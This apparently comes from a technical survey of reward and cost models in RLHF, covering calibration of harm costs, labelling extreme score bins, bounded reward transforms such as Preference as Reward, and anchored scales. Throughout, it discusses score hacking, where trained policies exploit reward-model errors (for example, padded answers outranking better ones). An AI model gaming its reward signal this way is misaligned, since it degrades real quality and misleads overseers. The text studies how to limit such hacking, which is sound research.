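The best Platt fit is a = 0.6 and b = 0. The cost model was overconfident, since a cost of −5, read as log odds, would mean that only one answer in 149 is harmful. Both methods correct this within the labelled range, but they disagree below that range.

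| Cost | Labelled answers | Cost read as log odds | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 100 | 4.7% | 14% | 14% |
| −5 | 100 | 0.67% | 4.7% | 5% |
| −8 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 5% |
| −12 | 0 | 0.0006% | 0.07% | 5% |

Below −5, where the labelled data ends, Platt scaling follows its logistic curve towards zero, while isotonic regression, as developers usually apply it, repeats its last value. At −12 the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 60, and no label supports either of them. The true rate of harmful answers there could be well above 5% if many of the lowest scores belong to harmful answers that the cost model badly misjudged.

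The flat value can also be misleading, although it looks cautious. If none of the 100 answers at −5 had been harmful, isotonic regression would have assigned a probability of exactly zero to every lower cost, but 100 harmless answers rule out only harm rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Neither method can add information that the scores lack. Both apply the same map to every prompt, although the same reward score can mean different things for a coding question and a poem. They still help a great deal within the range of the labels. For the reward model that had averaged 0.90, Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labels to cut the ECE from 0.455 to 0.073.

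### Results on fixed test sets

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report one of the lowest calibration errors for a reward model. They trained the model on users' reactions in real conversations, sorted into ordered grades, and tested it on RM-Bench, a public set of paired answers. They fitted a Platt map from score gaps to confidence on half of the pairs and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, against 8.81% for an older model, ArmoRM.

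WildReward was also more accurate when its confidence was higher. On the half of the pairs with the widest score gaps, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 77% or 78% on all pairs, depending on the model's size. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) similarly finds that well-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, though the correlation was imperfect.

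However, the fitting half and the test half came from the same benchmark, and nobody had optimised any of its answers against WildReward. The result shows that the map works for new pairs of the same kind, but not whether it would still work after policy training. Even with an ECE of 2.76%, the top bin could be as bad as the one in the invented example, where the ECE was 2.1%.

In the policies that Fu and colleagues trained, the reward model's predicted preference stopped tracking the win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, above about 0.8. They had used several methods of limiting score hacking, and those that altered the reward model itself gave worse calibration overall than those that only transformed its scores.

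The figure of 0.8 comes from one small base model, one dataset and a test set of 256 prompts, so it isn't a general constant. With that many prompts, a win rate near 80% has a margin of error of about five points. The figure also concerns averages, so a policy whose stated preference averages 0.8 and which wins 80% of the time could still be overconfident about half of its answers and underconfident about the rest.

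### A reward checked during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on a policy's own answers as training changed them. They used mathematics problems with known solutions, so they could check every answer against a key without affecting the reward.

Their reward came from a 26-billion-parameter "decision model", a language model with an output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Given a problem and an answer, but not the solution, it output the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They fitted a Platt map to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, froze it, and trained Qwen3-1.7B against the resulting probability for 100 steps. For comparison, they repeated the run with an ordinary language model judge that had the same underlying network and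 prompt but its own Platt map.

Over the 25,600 answers in each run, the decision model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 and the ordinary judge's was 0.141. The decision model's average probability stayed a steady four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. Score hacking would have pushed the average above the true accuracy, which never happened.

Training with the better-calibrated judge raised the policy's accuracy on a separate test from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key as the reward (76.9%). Training with the ordinary judge raised it to 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges was within the noise. Better calibration therefore didn't clearly produce a better policy, perhaps because the training algorithm used only the differences in score between answers to the same problem.

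The calibration failed in a second experiment, where the researchers trained on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The same decision model and Platt map gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

A change in the mix of answers could explain much of this. About 36% of the answers used to fit the map were correct. If correct and incorrect answers each kept the same distribution of scores but only 17% were correct, the log odds should all be about 1.0 lower than the map gives, and a stated 50% should be 27%. If the policy were right more than 36% of the time, the same effect would make the stated probabilities too low.

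The researchers also checked the top bin on fixed sets of answers from five subjects. The table covers answers to which the decision model gave a probability above 0.9 before Platt scaling.

| Subject | Answers above 0.9 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 224 | 94% |
| Following instructions | 197 | 91% |
| Mathematics | 128 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 49 | 76% |
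| Programming | 487 | 74% |

Programming had the most answers in the top bin and the lowest accuracy there. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can't detect the unusual case that makes a hidden test fail. The Platt map fitted on mathematics lowers a probability of 0.9 only to about 0.85, which is still too high for the programming answers in the top bin.

Judging harm may be more like judging programming than judging mathematics. A judge much larger than the policy can often redo a calculation, but whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they do with it. Harm has no answer key, and Safe RLHF's annotators agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

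Harm also involves much smaller probabilities. A judge that gave every answer a 5% chance of being harmful, when the true rate was 0.5%, would overstate the danger tenfold and still have an ECE of 4.5 points, below the decision model's 7.4. The experiment was short and used one small policy and one random seed, and the researchers' own company built the decision model. It is good evidence that a reward can stay roughly calibrated while a policy changes, but it isn't evidence of how a cost model behaves at −12.

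### Labelling the extreme bin

An evaluator can directly measure how often answers with costs around −12 are harmful by drawing a random sample of them from the trained policy and having people label each one as safe or harmful. Each answer should come from a different prompt, because 300 answers to ten prompts provide much less evidence than 300 answers to 300 prompts.

The labellers shouldn't know the scores. A labeller who knows that every answer scored −12 will expect safe answers and may skim. Mixing in answers from other bins, including some that experts have already judged harmful, keeps labellers alert and shows how many harmful answers they miss.

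Suppose labellers check 300 answers and find none harmful. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of such answers are harmful. One harmful answer among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. If the labellers miss a tenth of harmful answers, the 1% limit rises to 1.1%.

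If we read costs as log odds, a limit of 1% corresponds to a cost of −4.6. The next table shows how many answers people would have to label, without finding a harmful one, to support lower costs.

| Cost | Harmful answers, if the cost is read as log odds | Harmless labels needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 in 21 | 62 |
| −4.6 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| −7 | 1 in 1,100 | 3,300 |
| −10 | 1 in 22,000 | 66,000 |
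| −12 | 1 in 163,000 | 488,000 |

At one minute per answer, checking 300 answers takes five hours and checking 66,000 takes 1,100 hours. Few evaluators will do the second check, so they should report "below about 1%" for an answer that scores −10, rather than 1 in 22,000. A rate of 1% may be acceptable for rude remarks but far too high for instructions for making a weapon.

Messoudi and Mansar use the same binomial calculation to choose a threshold below which a system may release an answer without review. The developer lists candidate thresholds before seeing the labels and tests them in a fixed order, stopping at the first one whose error rate might exceed the target. Fixing both in advance matters because a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one will sometimes pick one that did well by chance. Across six datasets on moderation, safety and document search, this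 procedure exceeded the target error rate in 7.8% of settings. Simpler methods, such as using the model's probabilities without adjustment, exceeded it in roughly half.

A threshold test measures the overall harm rate below the threshold, so it can miss a higher rate among the answers with the lowest costs. Suppose 10,000 answers have costs below −5, and 500 of those have costs below −12. If 10% of the 500 are harmful and the rest of the 10,000 are safe, the overall rate is 0.5% and the threshold can pass a 1% test. The answers with the lowest costs therefore need to be sampled separately.

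### Why the check expires

A check on a bin, like the conformal intervals described earlier, applies only to the version of the policy that wrote the answers. If more training raises the share of harmful answers at −12 from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the harm rate in the bin rises fiftyfold, even if the cost model, the average cost and the Platt map do not change.

A scoring model's calibration can vary greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues compared guard models on answers from ten chatbots. One guard model, Llama-Guard2, had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Some of that gap may be noise, since small samples tend to inflate ECE. A trained policy usually differs less from its starting point than two companies' chatbots differ from each other, but its training has pushed it towards the scoring model's mistakes.

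Updating the map takes few labels. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests, 100 labelled programming answers reduced the decision model's ECE on programming from 0.142 to 0.090. But if 100 labels were spread across the whole scale, only a few would fall in the extreme bin, so a developer who refits the map still has to sample that bin separately.

The repeat check can be small if it only needs to catch a large change. If 5% of the answers in a bin are harmful, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A developer could label 60 extreme answers at every saved version of the policy and reserve the sample of 300 for the version meant for release.

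## Scales with a ceiling and a floor

Once a policy has produced an answer with an extreme score, labelling the answer shows how reliable the score was. A developer can also keep extreme scores out of training and the results table by converting raw scores to a scale with a fixed maximum and minimum. The evaluator's −12 would then no longer appear. But the conversion adds no information about the answers, so whether it helps depends on what the developer does with the scores.

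### What the common conversions do

Clipping moves any score outside a chosen interval to the nearest end of that interval. Running rescaling uses either the mean and standard deviation of the scores seen so far ("mean-std") or their lowest and highest values ("min-max"). The sigmoid is the logistic function, and the log-sigmoid is its logarithm. The table shows each conversion applied to the same five scores, which have a mean m of 0 and a standard deviation d of 8.

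| Conversion | Formula for a score s | −12 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to m ± d | min(max(s, m − d), m + d) | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean-std | (s − m) / d | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Min-max | (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) | 0.000006 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.999994 |
| Log-sigmoid | −log(1 + e^(−s)) | −12.0 | −4.02 | −0.69 | −0.018 | −0.000006 |

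Only min-max and the sigmoid have both a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. Mean-std has neither, since a score ten standard deviations above the mean becomes 10. The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of zero but no floor, and it barely changes very low scores. Clipping has limits, but in this version they change with the mean and standard deviation.

A safety classifier applies the sigmoid to its raw output to get a harm probability, so the sigmoid row also gives the harm probabilities for raw outputs from −12 to 12.

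The sigmoid treats a score as log odds, which makes sense for a cost whose zero is set by labels but not for a reward whose zero is arbitrary. Two versions of Beaver's reward model scored the same greeting at −11.4375 and 10.75, which the sigmoid turns into 0.00001 and 0.99998. How good the greeting appears therefore depends on which version scored it.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by first subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's score. They call an answer good if it would beat the reference, and train the policy on the log probability that its answer is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is the log-sigmoid of the score difference.

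### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues also subtract a reference score, but they use the sigmoid itself. Their method, Preference as Reward, trains the policy on

reward = σ(score of the new answer − score of the reference answer)

where σ is the sigmoid and the starting model writes the reference answer. Both scores contain the same constant for the prompt, so it cancels. The result is the reward model's own probability that the new answer beats the reference. A lead of 2 gives 0.88 whether the two scores are 3 and 1 or −9 and −11.

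The method averages this probability over ten reference answers by default. A single reference worked about as well, but applying the sigmoid without subtracting a reference score did much worse.

Subtraction also starts training where the sigmoid is steepest, because the policy's first answers resemble the references. Raising its lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. The reward model's probabilities stopped matching the win rate above about 0.8, and a policy with a reward of 0.8 can gain at most another 0.2.

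Fu and colleagues compared methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and having DeepSeek-V3 judge each policy against the starting model. The win rates in the table are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no better or worse than the starting model. The last column gives the average score the judge gave on a second benchmark.

| Method | Win rate | Mark out of 10 |
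|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4.6 |
| Untreated score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipping to a moving window | 0% | 1.3 |
| Squared-score penalty on the reward model | 0% | 1.5 |
| Mean-std | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The table compares policies at the end of the run, which puts methods that peaked early at a disadvantage. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Preference as Reward has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best policy saved during training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so stopping late does less harm. When they trained for a second pass, the win rate held up with Preference as Reward but declined with min-max and with the averaged reward models.

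The benefit also varied with the base model and the training algorithm. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, Preference as Reward kept the win rate near 74%, while the run without it fell to 40%. With GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell even with the method, but to 62% rather than the 52% reached without it. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B, the policy trained without the method finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

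Fu and colleagues suggest that the method helps mainly by steadying the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. The way GRPO normalizes rewards may be another reason. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five answers score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes their rewards into the range from 0.982 to 0.9997, but GRPO stretches them back to between −1.9 and 0.8. Without the sigmoid, they would run from −1.4 to 1.4, so the bound changes the spacing of the rewards but hardly reduces their spread.

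### Why some limits failed

The clipping window moved as the policy's average score changed. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the ceiling is 3.5. Once the policy has learned to score 6 on average, with the same standard deviation, the ceiling is 7.5, so the policy can keep gaining reward by raising its score. A fixed ceiling worked better. Fu and colleagues capped the score at constants such as 5 and found that lower caps reduced score hacking.

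The squared-score penalty, borrowed from Safe RLHF, doesn't bound scores, because it applies only to the answers the reward model was trained on. Mean-std has no bound either.

Under min-max, the raw score needed for the top reward of 1 also rises as the policy reaches new highs, yet the method did well, possibly because it shrinks the differences between scores. If scores have ranged from −5 to 15, min-max divides every difference by 20, which has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by 20. Fu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in that penalty improved the win rate even when the reward was unbounded. Preference as Reward also shrinks score differences, by a factor of at least four, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger effective penalty too. A fair comparison would tune the KL coefficient β separately for each method.

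The log-sigmoid shrinks the unit less. Fu and colleagues set its reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so most answers began below the reference, where a gain of 1 in score still adds between 0.5 and 1 to the reward. The log-sigmoid's lack of a floor may also have made the critic's task harder. The resulting policy still had a win rate of 53.8% before the correction for length. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many strengths of KL penalty and got better results from log-sigmoid training than from raw scores.

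Even a fixed floor and ceiling are not enough if the reward rises in the wrong place. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred on a lead of 3:

reward = σ(3 × (lead − 3))

The reward curve is almost flat at a lead of zero, so the policy learned slowly at first. Between leads of 2 and 4, the reward rises from 0.05 to 0.95, which strongly pushes the policy toward scores at which the reward model is unreliable. Score hacking appeared later in training.

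### What a bound limits

On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one answer's score can move the mean of 100 answers by at most 0.01. On a raw scale, a single answer wrongly scored at 1,000 raises that mean by about 10.

Bounding the reward also makes the critic's task easier, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the variance of the totals that the critic predicts, which also include the KL penalty. With their settings that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. Their training records still show a steadier critic.

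A bound also limits how strongly training can favour any one answer. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights answers by e^(reward/β). If every reward lies between 0 and B, no answer can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was before training, and the KL divergence can't exceed B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this form in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* and treat B as a setting for the developer to tune.

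In the earlier example, a phrase that appeared in one answer in a million scored 20, and at β = 1 it appeared in over 99% of the ideal policy's answers. If the developer first applies a sigmoid to the score, the phrase can become at most 2.7 times as common.

This protection disappears when β is small. Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, so the limit on the KL divergence was 200 and an answer could in principle become e^200 times as likely. The bound on the ideal policy therefore can't explain their results, which more plausibly come from the steadier critic and the small rewards for further gains.

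### What a bound can't change

The sigmoid always turns a higher score into a higher reward, so it can't change which answer to a given prompt ranks first. Suppose a padded answer scores 9, a better one scores 6, and the reference scores 5. Preference as Reward turns the first two scores into rewards of 0.98 and 0.73, so the padded answer still ranks first.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same answer before and after the conversion. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, and applying any strictly increasing function to the reward doesn't change its objective. An evaluator's counts also stay the same, because the answers with a cost above 0 are the same ones with a harm probability above 0.5.

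Reinforcement learning does respond to the size of the gap between scores. At β = 1, training on raw scores would multiply the starting model's odds of giving the padded answer over the better one by about 20. With Preference as Reward the factor is 1.3, so the policy still shifts toward the padded answer, but more slowly.

The size of the gap matters in the same way when the reward model is right. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the left-leaning reply has a reward of 1 and the neutral one has a reward of 2, training with β = 1 raises the neutral share to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 keep the same order but raise it to 69%.

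Even a full conversion to ranks doesn't correct errors in how the reward model orders answers. *InfAlign* (2024) considers procedures that depend only on an answer's percentile among the starting model's answers, which is another scale from 0 to 1. It proves that, for a given KL penalty and conversion, the trained policy's win rate, as judged by the reward model, is the same whichever reward model the developer uses. A reward model that orders answers badly would therefore give the same win rate as an accurate one.

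The rule about order has two exceptions. Clipping isn't strictly increasing, so it creates ties among all the answers beyond the same limit, and best-of-n has to choose among them arbitrarily. The choice can also change when a developer combines the converted score with another one. Suppose two safe answers have rewards of 3 and 1 and costs of −2 and −12. Picking the highest reward − cost selects the second answer, by 13 to 5. Replacing the costs with harm probabilities selects the first, by 2.9 to 1.0.

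### Detail lost near the ends

Any bounded scale squeezes an unlimited range of scores into a limited space, but this is often harmless. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two answers with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating a good reference. A person would see little difference between them, and the reward model probably can't measure it. Yet at β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while using the log-sigmoid raises it by only about 1%.

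Preference as Reward also changes that ratio by about 1%, but it differs from the log-sigmoid for poor answers. If one answer has a 1% chance of beating the reference and another has a 0.1% chance, the log-sigmoid still favours the first tenfold, while Preference as Reward hardly distinguishes them. The log-sigmoid may therefore be better for improving a policy's worst answers.

A fixed cap can remove distinctions that matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested a cap with two methods that steer a language model as it writes, without retraining it. The table gives the average raw score of the answers.

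| Score used for steering | Controlled decoding | Reward-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Capped | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Sigmoid centred on a threshold for each prompt | 3.37 | 3.40 |

With controlled decoding, the cap removed nearly all the benefit of steering. The same reward model steered and graded the answers, so these figures don't measure true quality. On about two-thirds of prompts in a separate check, GPT-4 rated answers from the sigmoid version at least as highly as those from raw scores.

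Min-max loses detail when one score is extreme. If ten sampled answers score between 0 and 4, min-max spreads them over the whole scale from 0 to 1. If one more answer scores −50, the original ten all land between 0.93 and 1. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest this is one reason min-max gave uneven results in their tests.

Rounding removes further detail. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1, so different scores above that point are tied even though the sigmoid is strictly increasing. Bfloat16 values are spaced much more closely near zero, so the format can still distinguish the harm probabilities for costs of −10 and −12.

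### Harm costs between 0 and 1

Pandit and colleagues use a classifier's harm probability as the cost, so it stays between 0 and 1, and an answer counts as unsafe above 0.5. A cost of −12 can't occur on this scale, but 0.000006 can, and it implies the same unsupported harm rate of one in 163,000 such answers.

A bounded cost reduces safety compensation. In the earlier example, System A's mean cost of −10 looked safer than System B's −4, although a tenth of A's answers were harmful and none of B's were. Applying a sigmoid to each answer's cost before averaging gives a mean harm probability of 10% for A and 1.8% for B, so B now looks safer.

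The conversion also makes a limit on the mean easier to interpret. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues required a mean cost of −3 or lower, which System A easily meets. A cost of −3 corresponds to a harm probability of 4.7%, but A would fail a limit of 4.7% on its mean probability. The developer still has to choose the limit carefully. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for classifying one answer, but as a limit on the mean it would allow a policy that gives plainly harmful answers 49% of the time.

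The drawback is that a harm probability hardly changes among the worst answers. Reducing a cost from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%, so a policy whose answers are all very harmful gets little reward for a partial improvement. A developer could instead train on

log(1 + e^C)

where C is the raw cost. This is the log-sigmoid turned upside down, with a floor at zero and no ceiling. It is close to zero for safe answers and close to C for very harmful ones, much like setting negative costs to zero in rectified policy optimisation. It prevents safety compensation, but a single answer wrongly scored at 50 can again dominate the average.

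Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether classifier-based costs work. A plain safety classifier did worse than the cost model of Dai and colleagues, but the costs it supplied were logits, the raw outputs before the sigmoid, which have no floor or ceiling. The result is evidence for keeping the harm rankings, but it isn't evidence against bounded costs.

Pandit and colleagues got better results with their classifier. They tested it with two training objectives: the adjustable multiplier from Safe RLHF and their own fixed penalty, which applies only when the mean cost exceeds its limit. People judged the policies' answers. The researchers leave a fuller separation of the classifier's effects to future work.

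| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 11 percentage points, and changing both raised it by 30. But the two cost models also differ in their starting network, training data and loss, so the bounded scale may have contributed little.

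Another test by Pandit and colleagues shows how much those other differences can matter. They retrained the classifier on Safe RLHF's own training data and tested it on the 1,000 labelled answers on which they had reported 57.8% accuracy for the Safe RLHF cost model. The classifier got 97% right. A bound can't explain that improvement, because applying a sigmoid to the cost model's scores would leave every answer on the same side of the border and the accuracy at 57.8%.

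Neither research team isolated the effect of the bound. A developer could do so by training two policies against the same cost model, one on raw costs with a limit of −3 and the other on the sigmoid of those costs with a limit of 4.7%, and having people label both policies' answers.

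## Scales tied to labelled reference points

A bound limits the range of a scale, while an anchor gives a point on it a meaning, and a scale can have one without the other. A sigmoid keeps reward scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.5 has no particular meaning if the raw zero was arbitrary. Cost scores in Safe RLHF are unbounded, but their zero has a meaning because labellers marked answers as safe or unsafe.

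Reward and cost scores anchored to labelled reference points become less trustworthy far from those points. Thermometers have a similar limitation. The Celsius scale originally had two anchors, the freezing and boiling points of water, which set where zero lies and how large a degree is. The scale extends beyond both points, but a particular thermometer may not work there. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure −60 °C even if its marks at 0 and 100 are perfectly placed.

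### Three kinds of anchor

A developer can give each prompt a fixed reference answer. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), the reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and judges whether the policy's is better. The paper argues that changes in the data affect such relative judgements less than absolute scores. But a score of zero then means that an answer is as good as its reference, and references vary in quality. An answer that only matches an excellent reference may be better than an answer to another prompt that easily beats a poor one.

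With a labelled threshold, people judge each answer against the same standard, such as "safe", whatever the prompt. A cost model's zero is one such threshold, and it fixes a single point on the scale.

Ordered grades with written descriptions provide several thresholds. For WildReward, Peng and colleagues used four grades of user reaction: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The model estimates the probability that an answer belongs above each of the three boundaries between grades, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. The score therefore has labelled reference points and always lies between 1 and 4.

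### Why two thresholds settle level and spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work with a reward model that gives each answer two numbers, a score r and a spread s. The model assumes that opinions of the answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, so a large spread means that people disagree about it. Then

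P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Comparisons do not determine the level of the scores, as is also true under the Bradley-Terry model. Here they do not determine the spread either. For example, scores of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 imply that 76% of people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem with spread by assuming the same amount of noise for every answer.

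Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for single answers, which record whether an answer passes a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of opinions that put the answer above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals those shares. Each pass rate gives one equation, and the two equations have a single solution:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

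r = τ₁ + s × z₁

The table solves them for thresholds of 0 and 1.

| Pass rate at 0 | Pass rate at 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 3.09 | 2.75 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

In the first row, half of all opinions put the answer above 1, so its score must be 1. The other two rows differ by only one opinion in a thousand, but the score falls from 14.6 to 9.0. Lowering the second pass rate in the first row by the same amount, to 0.499, would change the score by only 0.0025.

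The formula is so sensitive there because both thresholds are far in the tail, where the spread depends on the tiny share of opinions between them. With 1,000 labels at the rates in the second row, the expected number between the thresholds is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. In that case z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. In both rows, 99.9% of opinions put the answer above the lower threshold, which is much safer to report than 14.6 or 9.0.

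The same happens below the anchors. On a harm scale, where "passing" means exceeding a given level of harm, pass rates of 0.002 and 0.001 give a score of −13.6, while 0.003 and 0.001 give −8.0. A second anchor for a cost model, such as "safe even for a child to read", would therefore help score answers near the two standards but do little to make a cost of −12 more precise.

Fang and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true scores and spreads as comparisons and anchor labels accumulate. The theorem assumes that the true values lie within fixed limits, and it measures the error as an average over answers like those in the training data. It gives no guarantee for an unusual answer far outside that data.

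Stated strengths of preference might also determine the spread of the scores. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) considers a model that subtracts a known margin for each stated strength from the score gap, then divides the result by an unknown scale for the prompt. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each by a margin of 1. If A beats C by a margin of 2, the margins add up, so adjusting the three scores can offset them and the scale remains unknown. If A beats C by a margin of only 1, no adjustment can offset all three margins, and the discrepancy determines the scale. A single comparison can never determine the scale, and most prompts in the paper's training data had only one pair of answers. Margins also can't determine the level of the scores, because they apply only to gaps.

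### Results with two anchors

Preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from model scores. They scored every answer with either Skywork, a public reward model, or one of two DeepSeek-V4 language models, which graded six qualities such as accuracy and completeness. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

Passing the upper threshold therefore means ranking in the top quarter of the training answers, as judged by a machine. It doesn't mean the answer is good enough to publish, and the same threshold would be harder to pass on a dataset of better answers. Each answer got only one verdict per threshold, so the network had to estimate pass rates from similar answers. The spread it learned may partly reflect how hard the machine's verdicts are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

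The comparisons came from four datasets with split votes: MultiPref (8,000 comparisons), HelpSteer2 (9,000), HelpSteer3 (20,000) and PersonalLLM (40,000), whose votes come from ten reward models. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for selected runs with Llama networks of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Network and dataset | Bradley-Terry | Score and spread, no anchors | Two anchors, Skywork labels | Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels |
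|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |

The gains are large on MultiPref, the smallest dataset, and near zero in two of the other rows. In tests with the smallest network, using half the anchor labels gave nearly the full benefit.

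Some of the gain may come from the labelling models' knowledge rather than from anchoring. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and the baselines were not trained on its labels. A fairer baseline would also train the Bradley-Terry model on Skywork's labels, in the form of extra comparisons. But copying the labelling model cannot explain all of the gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% and two of the networks trained with its labels on smaller datasets scored higher.

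Fang and colleagues also optimised a 1-billion-parameter policy against reward models trained on MultiPref and measured quality with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. The anchored models selected better answers in best-of-n, with n up to 64. Quality stayed high throughout reinforcement learning with the anchored models, but fell quickly with the unanchored score-and-spread model and with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. Selecting by a low quantile of the predicted opinions, which penalises answers with a large spread, improved best-of-n further.

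### Reward models that learn grades

Labellers can grade comparisons or single answers, and only grades for single answers fix a level.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train a reward model on comparisons graded on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns thresholds that match the gap between two responses' scores to a grade. It might learn that a gap below 0.5 means roughly equal and a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 means slightly better. The thresholds give gaps a meaning in words, but adding a constant to every score still changes neither the gaps nor the grades. The thresholds also don't limit how large the scores can grow. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model grades every training comparison correctly, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so they add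 a penalty for large thresholds.

The experiments trained three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared the new method with three older ways of using graded preferences. The older methods rely on hand-picked numbers, such as a required gap of 3 for "significantly better". The main version of the new method beat the best older one in three of the six combinations of model and dataset on RewardBench, and in four of six on RM-Bench.

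With one language model and the HelpSteer2 dataset, ordinary Bradley-Terry training produced a reward model that scored the worse answer higher in 433 RewardBench comparisons, by an average of 3.8. The new method reduced the number of errors to 282 and the average gap to 0.5. The drop in the number of errors is solid evidence of improvement, but the 87% drop in their size is weaker evidence because the two models' scores have different units and the penalty on thresholds tends to keep the new model's gaps small.

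Thresholds worked much better when the model learned them together with the scores. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, the jointly trained model predicted the grade to within one step 72.5% of the time. The best result from fitting thresholds to already trained reward models was 48.7%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to grade single answers on a scale from 1 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each grade, and the score is the average of the grades weighted by those probabilities. Training on 130,000 comparisons raises the probability that the preferred answer has the higher grade. Optional labels mark answers as bad, normal or good, and training moves the grades of labelled answers towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively.

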